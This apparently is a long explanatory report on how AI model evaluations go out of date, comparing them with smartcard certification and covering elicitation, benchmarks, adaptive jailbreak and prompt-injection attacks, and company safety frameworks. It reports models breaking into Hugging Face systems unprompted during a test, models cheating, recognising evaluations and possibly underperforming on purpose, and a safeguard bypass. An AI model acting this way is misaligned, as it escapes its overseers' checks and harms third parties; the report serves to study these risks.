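Checking what the AI finds is the harder part. Models sometimes report flaws that don't exist or misjudge how serious a flaw is. An attacker can ignore the false alarms and use whatever works, while a laboratory has to justify each finding to the vendor and the certification body. Besides the HAWK attack, Claude spent a week finding a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. That attack was still far too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.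 The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

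## How do AI evaluations go out of date?

The AI models that help attackers must themselves be evaluated, and the results can go out of date within months. Evaluators assess a model's capabilities, meaning what it could do by itself or help somebody do. They separately assess whether its safeguards, such as refusal training and misuse filters, still work when people try to get round them.

A company can defend releasing a model by arguing that it is too weak to do serious harm, or that it is strong but well guarded. The first argument fails when somebody gets the model to do more than the evaluators did, and the second fails when somebody finds a way past the safeguards.

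### Two threat models

Evaluators often need opposite conditions for the two kinds of test. When OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in July 2026, it left off the safeguards it uses for released models, since a refusal would have looked like inability. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that during the test the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. Smartcard laboratories don't face this risk, because the cards they test don't attack other systems.

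Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the model's safeguards. The company told ITPro that in more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The testing did not measure what the model could do without its safeguards.

| | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators ask | What can the model do, alone or with a person? | Can people make the model do what its safeguards should prevent? |
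| What they assume about the attacker | Computing budget, tools, ability to train the model further | Skill, number of attempts, knowledge of the safeguards |
| Reassuring result | The model fails the task | The attempts at misuse fail |
| What makes the result out of date | Better or cheaper ways to bring out the model's ability | New bypasses, or old ones that somebody has adapted |

Companies sometimes describe the attacker loosely. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic set itself the standard of being "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, and listed seven criteria for meeting it. Testers have to decide for themselves what "persistent attempts" includes, as they do with "sophisticated means" in IEC 62443.

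If the worry is that a model will do harm by itself, there may be no human attacker at all. The model might then do badly on a test on purpose, which no chip does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn of this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

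### More from the same model

A model's measured ability can rise even if its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. This happens because people keep finding better methods of elicitation after an evaluation ends. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to bring out all that a model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart give an early example. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the buffer overflows. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, a program that supplies tools and organises the model's work. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

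An attacker doesn't need much money for this. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, took a downloadable model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and gave themselves a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. They tried five kinds of improvement:

- letting the model attempt each exercise several times
- allowing more steps in each attempt
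- having the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own correct solutions
- having the model reorganise the way it works

Within that budget, they raised the model's score on a set of hacking exercises to more than 40% above its starting level, without a stronger model or outside help. The exercises came from a competition for high school students, and the final test contained only 36 of them, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on real networks. It is more informative about official evaluations, because the published tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had covered only one of the five improvements, repeated attempts.

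The clearest recent measurements show how results change with the computing budget. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model can use on a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens and no retraining, the same model managed tasks that take an expert about four hours.

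A low token limit hurts results most on the longest tasks, and those results matter most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its simulated network The Last Ones, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

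Cheaper computing alone can make an evaluation result out of date. A criminal who can afford 2.5 million tokens per task today could afford 50 million once the price per token has fallen by 95%.

Testing with very large budgets is expensive for evaluators too. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount (AISI). If each doubling added four percentage points, going from 60% to 80% would take five doublings, or 32 times the budget.

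More computing helps more on some tasks than others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, collected results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, using 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computing. Scores in hacking, advanced mathematics and computer administration kept rising well past the usual limits, but scores on a set of difficult medical conversations levelled off early.

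AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. Attackers often can, because it's clear whether an exploit worked. But attackers can't always try again. Wei and colleagues point out that a real login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords.

Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones, so a fixed budget understates the capabilities of each new generation by more. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in progress is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish a curve of scores at different budgets rather than a single score.

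An evaluation can go out of date when a model changes but keeps its name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both of the institute's simulated networks. In three of ten attempts, it took control of Cooling Tower, one of the two networks, which no model had solved before. A reader who saw only the first result could not have told from the model's name that the result no longer applied.

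### Can a test show that a model can't do something?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Passing proves that the model has an ability, but a model that has it may still fail because nobody has found the right way to ask. They say more thorough testing can't solve this, since evaluators have no principled way to know when they have found everything the model can do.

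This seems right for a model acting by itself, which might use abilities that no evaluator has discovered. Misuse is more manageable, because evaluators only need to get as much out of the model as attackers could, and they may have advantages, such as a version without safety training. They can also raise the budget until the score stops rising. But a score that has stopped rising is only evidence about the scaffold and tools they used, and somebody may publish a better scaffold the following month.

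As with chips, it matters why a reassuring result turned out to be wrong. If attackers could afford 50 million tokens on the day of the test but the evaluators stopped at 2.5 million, the evaluators missed a capability that a sensible threat model would have covered, and they could have avoided the mistake by spending more. If the price fell later, or somebody invented a new tool, the threat model went out of date. Evaluators can guard against that only by leaving a margin or testing again.

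### Twelve defences, tested again

Safeguards can look much stronger than they are if testers don't adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations retested 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, users get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user.

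The developers of these defences had mostly tested them with fixed collections of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs on small computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence. They used several automated methods that learn from failed attempts, and held an online contest with more than 500 participants. They scored each defence as its developers had, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

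Adapted attacks defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against two of the defences, a standard set of attacks worked as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks worked more than 95% of the time. In a contest, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had always failed.

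A fixed list of attacks overstates safety for three reasons. Attacks get onto the list because they worked against an earlier model, so later developers have had time to prepare for them. Developers can also block every attack on the list without fixing the underlying weakness. Finally, scores count only one attempt at each attack, while a real attacker can keep trying.

If a filter has an independent 99% chance of blocking each attempt, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts for the same chance.

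Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and did not measure how much effort each attack took, so nobody could use their results to calculate the kind of attack-potential score that a Common Criteria laboratory would give a chip. They also tested each defence alone, while companies usually combine several. The study is therefore strong evidence against the original test results but weaker evidence about how hard it is to misuse a commercial model.

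The original evaluations were already too weak when they were done, so old threat models were not really to blame. Nasr and colleagues used existing ideas for attacks, and researchers working on fooling image-recognition systems had learned years earlier that a defence needs testing by people who adapt their attacks to it. The smartcard rule that laboratories must look for new attacks, and not just try listed ones, would have helped.

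### Tests that wear out

A set of test questions can become useless even if the threat model behind it is still sound. AI models may get nearly everything right (saturation), they may have seen the answers during training, or the questions may have been faulty from the start. All three problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used to report progress. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

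OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that 59.4% of them were flawed. Many had hidden tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because they didn't use a function name that the problem never specified. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out, so this kind of error is hard to catch.

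The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the set. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best score was already close to that.

Yet some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description never made explicit, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the software's release notes. OpenAI also prompted three models from different companies, and all of them could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the wording for some problems. Faulty questions lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so it's hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

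Changes to the test setup can also change the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' results rose significantly when the research group improved its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. The group now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, shows how quickly models can improve on a hard test. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, they reported that even the best models scored below 10%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 53%, even though it refused 9% of the questions (*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*). In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because tools and larger budgets raise scores, and refusals can make a model with strong safeguards look less capable than it is. But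 the increase is far too large for these differences to explain most of it. Stanford's AI Index warned in 2026 that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", as Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports.

A saturated test still proves that a model can do at least what the test contains. But if every new model solves every hacking exercise, evaluators can no longer use the exercises to reassure anyone that a model falls short of some more dangerous level.

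### The price of a harder test

Evaluators then need harder tests, which can be very expensive for hacking. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. The flaws have to be unpublished because a model's training data may include descriptions of published ones.

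To do this responsibly, Canal said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Cybench, an existing hacking benchmark, has 40 exercises. At those prices, 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone had built a test around them. The flaws wouldn't stay useful for long, because each one loses its value as a test once it becomes public.

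One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the flaws would be in software other people use.

Building simulated networks avoids the exploit market, but this takes time. AISI spent five months on the range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in hours.

Evaluators also have little time with the models. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks before a release, and that they often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. These constraints rule out large token budgets, so the results are more likely to understate what the model can do. Chan traced these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them, much as Common Criteria laboratories do with vendors.

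### Chips, hosted models and released weights

After a laboratory certifies a chip, attackers improve but the design usually stays the same. With an AI system, the product can change as well. The company updates the model and its filters, and customers connect it to email, company databases or other programs, which gives outsiders new places to plant instructions. Attackers also get better tools, including newer AI models that help them attack both ordinary products and other AI systems. Nasr and colleagues used language models in some of their automated attacks, so each stronger model may make it easier to break the safeguards of older ones.

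Even the seriousness of a known jailbreak can change. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks of its hacking safeguards, with levels from 0 to 4. Raters consider how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily people can use it and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0.

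A jailbreak's severity rating can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but today it would rate 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Rating jailbreaks against existing tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. However, the comparison includes other companies' models, so as all models become more dangerous, a jailbreak of any one company's model could look less serious.

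A hosted AI model is easier to retest and update than a chip. It runs on computers that its company controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the company can test it again at any time and update it for everyone at once. If the weights are released, anyone can download the model and run it privately, and the company can't update those copies.

| | Certified chip | Hosted model | Released weights |
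|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it after the test? | Usually nobody, apart from some software | The company | Anyone with a copy |
| Who can test it again? | Laboratories and anyone who buys one | The company and those it gives access | Anyone |
| Who can repair safeguards already in use? | Often nobody | The company, for all users | Each user, who can also remove them |
| Who can take it out of use? | The issuer, by replacing or blocking cards | The company | Nobody |

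Fable 5 shows how fast an AI evaluation can go out of date. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way to make it identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior US officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the government restricted foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

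Anthropic trained a better filter, and government researchers tested the old and new versions. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 22 days after its release (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By contrast, most owners of chips with the EUCLEAK flaw can never repair them.

The safeguards were meant to prevent this use of the model, so the bypass was a missed weakness rather than a new kind of threat. It was narrow, so it doesn't contradict the 1,000 hours of earlier testing that found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government did lift its restrictions.

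The quick repair had drawbacks. Harmless users lost access to the model for almost three weeks, and the new filter blocks more innocent requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that the filter stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but that figure covers only one known attack. Given the study of the 12 defences, the more useful figure would be how often the filter stops people who know about it and adapt to it. Each update also changes the system, so earlier results may no longer apply, much as a patch takes a firewall out of its certified configuration.

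None of this is possible once a model's weights are released. Users can remove the safeguards, so evaluators have to judge the model by its capabilities alone, including any that people may draw out years later. The model that Wei and colleagues improved in eight hours had released weights, and no company could have stopped them. Even a flawed passport is easier to deal with, because it expires and a government can refuse to accept it.

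Released weights do let outsiders repeat an old evaluation on exactly the same model with newer methods. With a hosted model, they depend on the company to keep the old version available.

Theft can also turn a hosted model into a released one. Barnett and Thiergart reported in 2024 that experts thought a determined government could steal the weights of leading models. The company could still update its own copy after a theft, but the thieves would have a copy without the company's filters and could train it further.

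## What do AI evaluation regimes do to stay current?

An AI evaluation regime consists of the tests, thresholds, reviews and rules used to judge whether a system is safe enough to train, use or release. A company that hosts its own model can retest it at any time, but tests cost money and a bad result can delay a release, so it matters what obliges the company to test. The leading companies mostly write their own rules. The European Union adds some duties through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors.

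### What sets off a new evaluation

Anthropic formerly used numerical thresholds to decide when a full assessment was due. Its October 2024 policy required one after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods.

The interval was previously three months. Anthropic (2026) says it extended the interval to avoid rushed work. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. More frequent testing can therefore make results less accurate, because a rushed test is more likely to understate what a model can do.

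The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and contains no compute figure. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered.

Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. The first two came out six months apart, in February and August 2026. At that interval, the situation a report describes can be seven months old by the time the next one appears.

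OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's main thresholds, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The table compares the *Frontier Governance Framework* with Anthropic's policy.

| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | New Risk Report every three to six months | Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models |
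| More training | No set amount | Update if training materially changes what the model can do |
| Capability gain | Extra analysis when Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model | Lighter tests if a model's risks may have materially changed |
| New deployment | Extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Tests before deployment; update if new uses or integrations materially increase risk |
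| Incident | No separate trigger | Update after a serious incident |

Most of these triggers depend on words such as "significantly" and "materially", and the company decides when they apply. A trigger based on a fourfold increase in compute was easier for outsiders to check, although it may have been a poor guide to danger.

Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The September 2025 version calls for a further assessment when a model gains meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

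OpenAI's six-monthly check has three exemptions, which come from the EU Code. OpenAI doesn't have to update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The first exemption could cause trouble because people can get much more out of an unchanged model with a better scaffold or a larger token budget, and a company could argue that this doesn't change the model's capabilities. OpenAI has reason to read the rule more broadly, because its framework treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling".

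The Code itself is clearer on this point. Its examples of reasons to update a report include better evaluation methods and other outside developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. Of these rules, this is the closest to the EUCC's reassessment of unchanged products.

OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk "may no longer hold". If these conditions are precise enough, its staff will know what to watch for after release.

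Companies also test their safeguards between formal reports. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between April and September on its filters for biological weapons. In October it declared the goal met. Such a system can try a new kind of attack as soon as somebody adds it, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

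### The thresholds, and who can change them

A threshold describes what a model must be able to do before the company needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds also describe an attacker, much as the security levels in IEC 62443 do. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons applies to AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one describes a well-funded team and a model that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

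OpenAI's highest tier for hacking includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

OpenAI and Anthropic both compare new models with a baseline that is partly fixed in the past. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a beginner make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its higher weapons threshold. Fixing the baseline is sensible because if it moved every year, each model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, which is a problem with Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks.

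The companies can change the thresholds themselves:

- At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.
- At OpenAI, senior safety, security and legal staff and executives can propose changes to the governance framework. The legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to two boards or their committees for oversight. OpenAI must also review the framework at least once every 12 months.

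The EU Code is harder for a single company to change. The AI Act directs the European Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions to the Code, but sets no schedule for them.

Companies that set their own rules can update them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while the system controls in IEC 62443 have not changed since 2013. But a company can also change a threshold just as its models approach it.

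Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult this is to judge from outside. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

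The July version clarified that AI progress as a whole has to speed up for models to cross this part of the threshold. If AI tools doubled the pace of research but a chip shortage halved it again, progress would continue at the old rate and the models would not cross it. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement.

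That argument is coherent, but the new wording took effect a week before 15 July, the date the August Risk Report describes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change near the beginning, so readers could at least see that it had happened.

OpenAI's response to its Astra model shows that a company can also act quickly against its own commercial interest. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* justified stronger safeguards by citing the break-in at Hugging Face during a test and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. After more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold.

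Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, and the company required a review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

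### What outside reviewers have found

METR has done much of the outside review so far, and the companies have given it very different levels of access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report as evidence. They call their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

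The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

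A conclusion that depends on models' limited capability can go out of date with the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues' review is therefore reassuring about models as of July, but much less so about those released afterwards.

METR then got closer access. From October, six of its staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). In November, METR drew on extensive unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic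 had done so.

The two METR reviews came out about 14 and 16 weeks after the date the Risk Report described. This is quick for an outside review but slow compared with the pace of model releases, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime.

Reviewers have tried several ways of stating what their conclusions cover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an assessment that Anthropic also meant to apply to future models within a specified scope. METR's March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) had to deal with two versions of that report less than three weeks apart, and METR promised another review if the public version changed in ways that affected METR's opinion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that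 it covers 16 February to 16 March.

### How often must outsiders look again?

AI evaluation regimes have few firm dates. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made the underlying commitments voluntarily in an accord signed in September.

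These deadlines set when the auditors start, but not how often they must return. The auditors are also due to be hired a month before the first standards come out, so early audits may differ a lot between companies.

The companies' own documents don't fill the gap. Anthropic plans a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report's substance in two situations:

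- The report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

When a full review is required, Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. OpenAI states in its governance framework only that it "may" consult outside experts, and gives no interval.

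### Audit findings that lapse

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding system. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information and examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would check the company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

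These levels describe how confident the auditors can be in their findings, whereas the AVA_VAN levels describe how strong an attacker the product must resist. A level 4 audit could therefore still rest on an old threat model, unless the auditors also checked the threat model.

Brundage and colleagues deal with ageing directly. They expect some conclusions to become misleading "within days or weeks", so each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. They would combine:

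- periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture
- reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident
- continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour and its settings

For example, an auditor might find that a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with hacking. The finding could apply only to the current versions of the filter and the model, and only while no bypass is known. It would then lapse the day researchers discovered a bypass, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. A Common Criteria certificate would stay valid after such a discovery until somebody withdrew it.

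This only works if the auditors choose the right assumptions and somebody notices when one fails. An auditor who never considered larger token budgets wouldn't list them as a condition. Buyers would also have to check whether a finding still applied each time they relied on it.

Some of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that could benefit from it, including METR, the certification company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. To reduce conflicts of interest, the proposal recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also recommends a body to supervise the auditors and revoke their accreditation if necessary. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no authority that had ever used a similar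 power under Common Criteria.

### RAND's seven regimes

Other industries offer some evidence about what makes companies follow security rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares seven American regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study is about protecting AI models from theft and tampering, so it applies only partly to tests of what models can do.

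The researchers found that an effective regime needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, checks that companies comply, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security. Requirements should also suit each company's risk and resources, and the people who write them should consult those affected.

Mitch and colleagues then compared four options for AI:

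| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards backed by law | High | High | High |
| Approval for companies that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. To keep up with change, the first option would include quarterly risk reports and penetration tests by the government, while the second and third would rely on regular vulnerability scans and "periodic" outside audits.

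Of the four elements, the companies' current frameworks are weakest on penalties. If Anthropic's staff report a serious breach of its policy and the company confirms it, Anthropic must tell its board but only "may" tell the public.

### Certifying AI with security methods

Some standards try to bring AI into ordinary security certification. ISO/IEC 25959, for example, applies attack potential, a measure of the effort an attack requires, to deep learning. Buyers would learn more from this measure than from success rates alone, such as those in the study of the 12 defences.

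The existing points would probably fit language models as badly as they fit phones. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak within minutes, so nearly every model would fail. A table for AI might work better if it also counted the attempts an attack takes, since a company can block users who keep trying.

A component that has learned its behaviour from data has no list of behaviours to check. Any method for evaluating products that contain AI has to deal with this problem, including the French proposal on the programme of the 2026 Common Criteria conference.

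For an ordinary product, the developer writes down what each function should do, and the evaluator tests whether it does. If a card is supposed to lock after three wrong PINs, the evaluator can enter three wrong PINs and check that it locks. A face-recognition system has no document that gives the right answer for every possible picture. Even a small greyscale picture, 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, can take more than 10^24,000 forms.

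The developer can show that the system makes few mistakes on a large set of test pictures. But an attacker may search for the rare picture that fools it.

Updates cause a similar problem. When a vendor patches ordinary software, it can usually identify the functions it has changed, and the evaluator can focus on them. Retraining a neural network may change its behaviour anywhere, so it is much harder to argue that a change is minor.

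One way to avoid this problem is to certify the ordinary software around the model. For example, if that software stops an AI agent from paying out more than €1,000 without a person's approval, an evaluator can test the limit regardless of how the model behaves. This is useful, but it has the same weakness as other narrow certificates, because the agent could still do plenty of harm without exceeding the limit.

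The AI Underwriting Company updates AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, every quarter. A certificate lasts a year, and its holder must have the agent tested again at least every quarter. Certified agents are therefore tested against a new attack within six months of the company accepting it, provided the company adds it at the next revision and the tester tries it at the next test. The update lag for the hypothetical five-year certificate is 90 months.

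Insurance gives the AI Underwriting Company a reason to want strict tests, since it may have to pay when an agent fails. But it also benefits when more companies get certified. Quarterly revision doesn't guarantee good tests, and AIUC-1 is too recent for anyone to know whether certified agents fail less often.

### Lists of attacks on AI

Testers can find attacks to try in several public catalogues. One of these, MITRE's ATLAS, is modelled on ATT&CK and describes the techniques attackers use against AI systems. MITRE began it in 2020 under another name and added a group of techniques for attacking AI agents in October 2025. Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS accepts realistic demonstrations by researchers as well as attacks by criminals, so it can include a new technique before it has harmed anyone.

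OWASP, the organisation behind the web testing guide, also publishes shorter lists of the ten most important risks. It first released a list for applications built on language models in August 2023 and revised it in November 2024. It released a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. These lists name broad types of weakness, such as prompt injection, so a tester who has tried one old prompt injection could claim to have covered that item.

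Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework mentions ATLAS or the OWASP lists. OpenAI's document draws on more general standards for managing AI risk, including ISO 42001 and a NIST framework. AIUC-1 maps its requirements to both catalogues, but certification is voluntary. A smartcard laboratory has to consider every attack in the JHAS catalogue, while the testers of a frontier AI model can largely decide which attacks to try.

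## Which update mechanisms work, and would they work for AI?

There are at least eight ways to keep evaluations current, including making testers try every attack on a list. Reassessing products soon after experts accept a new attack would shorten the update lag most, but schemes have little experience with it, so the case for it is based mainly on arithmetic. No study seems to have compared attacks on certified products before and after a scheme adopted any of these mechanisms.

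| Mechanism | Effect on update lag | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing expert group with an attack list | Shortens recognition and drafting | Experts' time | JHAS's revisions since 2002 |
| Scheduled catalogue revisions | Limit drafting time | Regular review of every entry | ATT&CK, HITRUST |
| Fresh intelligence for each test | Removes drafting and transition | Months of work per test | British bank tests |
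| Expiry dates | Limit remaining certificate life | Retesting products for no particular reason | Two-year American listings |
| Reassessment after an event | Removes most of the remaining life | Spare laboratory capacity | Very little so far |
| Forced retirement | Ends old certificates on a set date | A rush for replacements | FIPS 140-2 |
| Rewards for outside finders | Shorten recognition | Prize money | Outsiders' record with certified chips |
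| Testing against a stronger attacker | None, but results stay true for longer | Bigger tests, fewer passes | Arithmetic only |

### Attack lists and fresh intelligence

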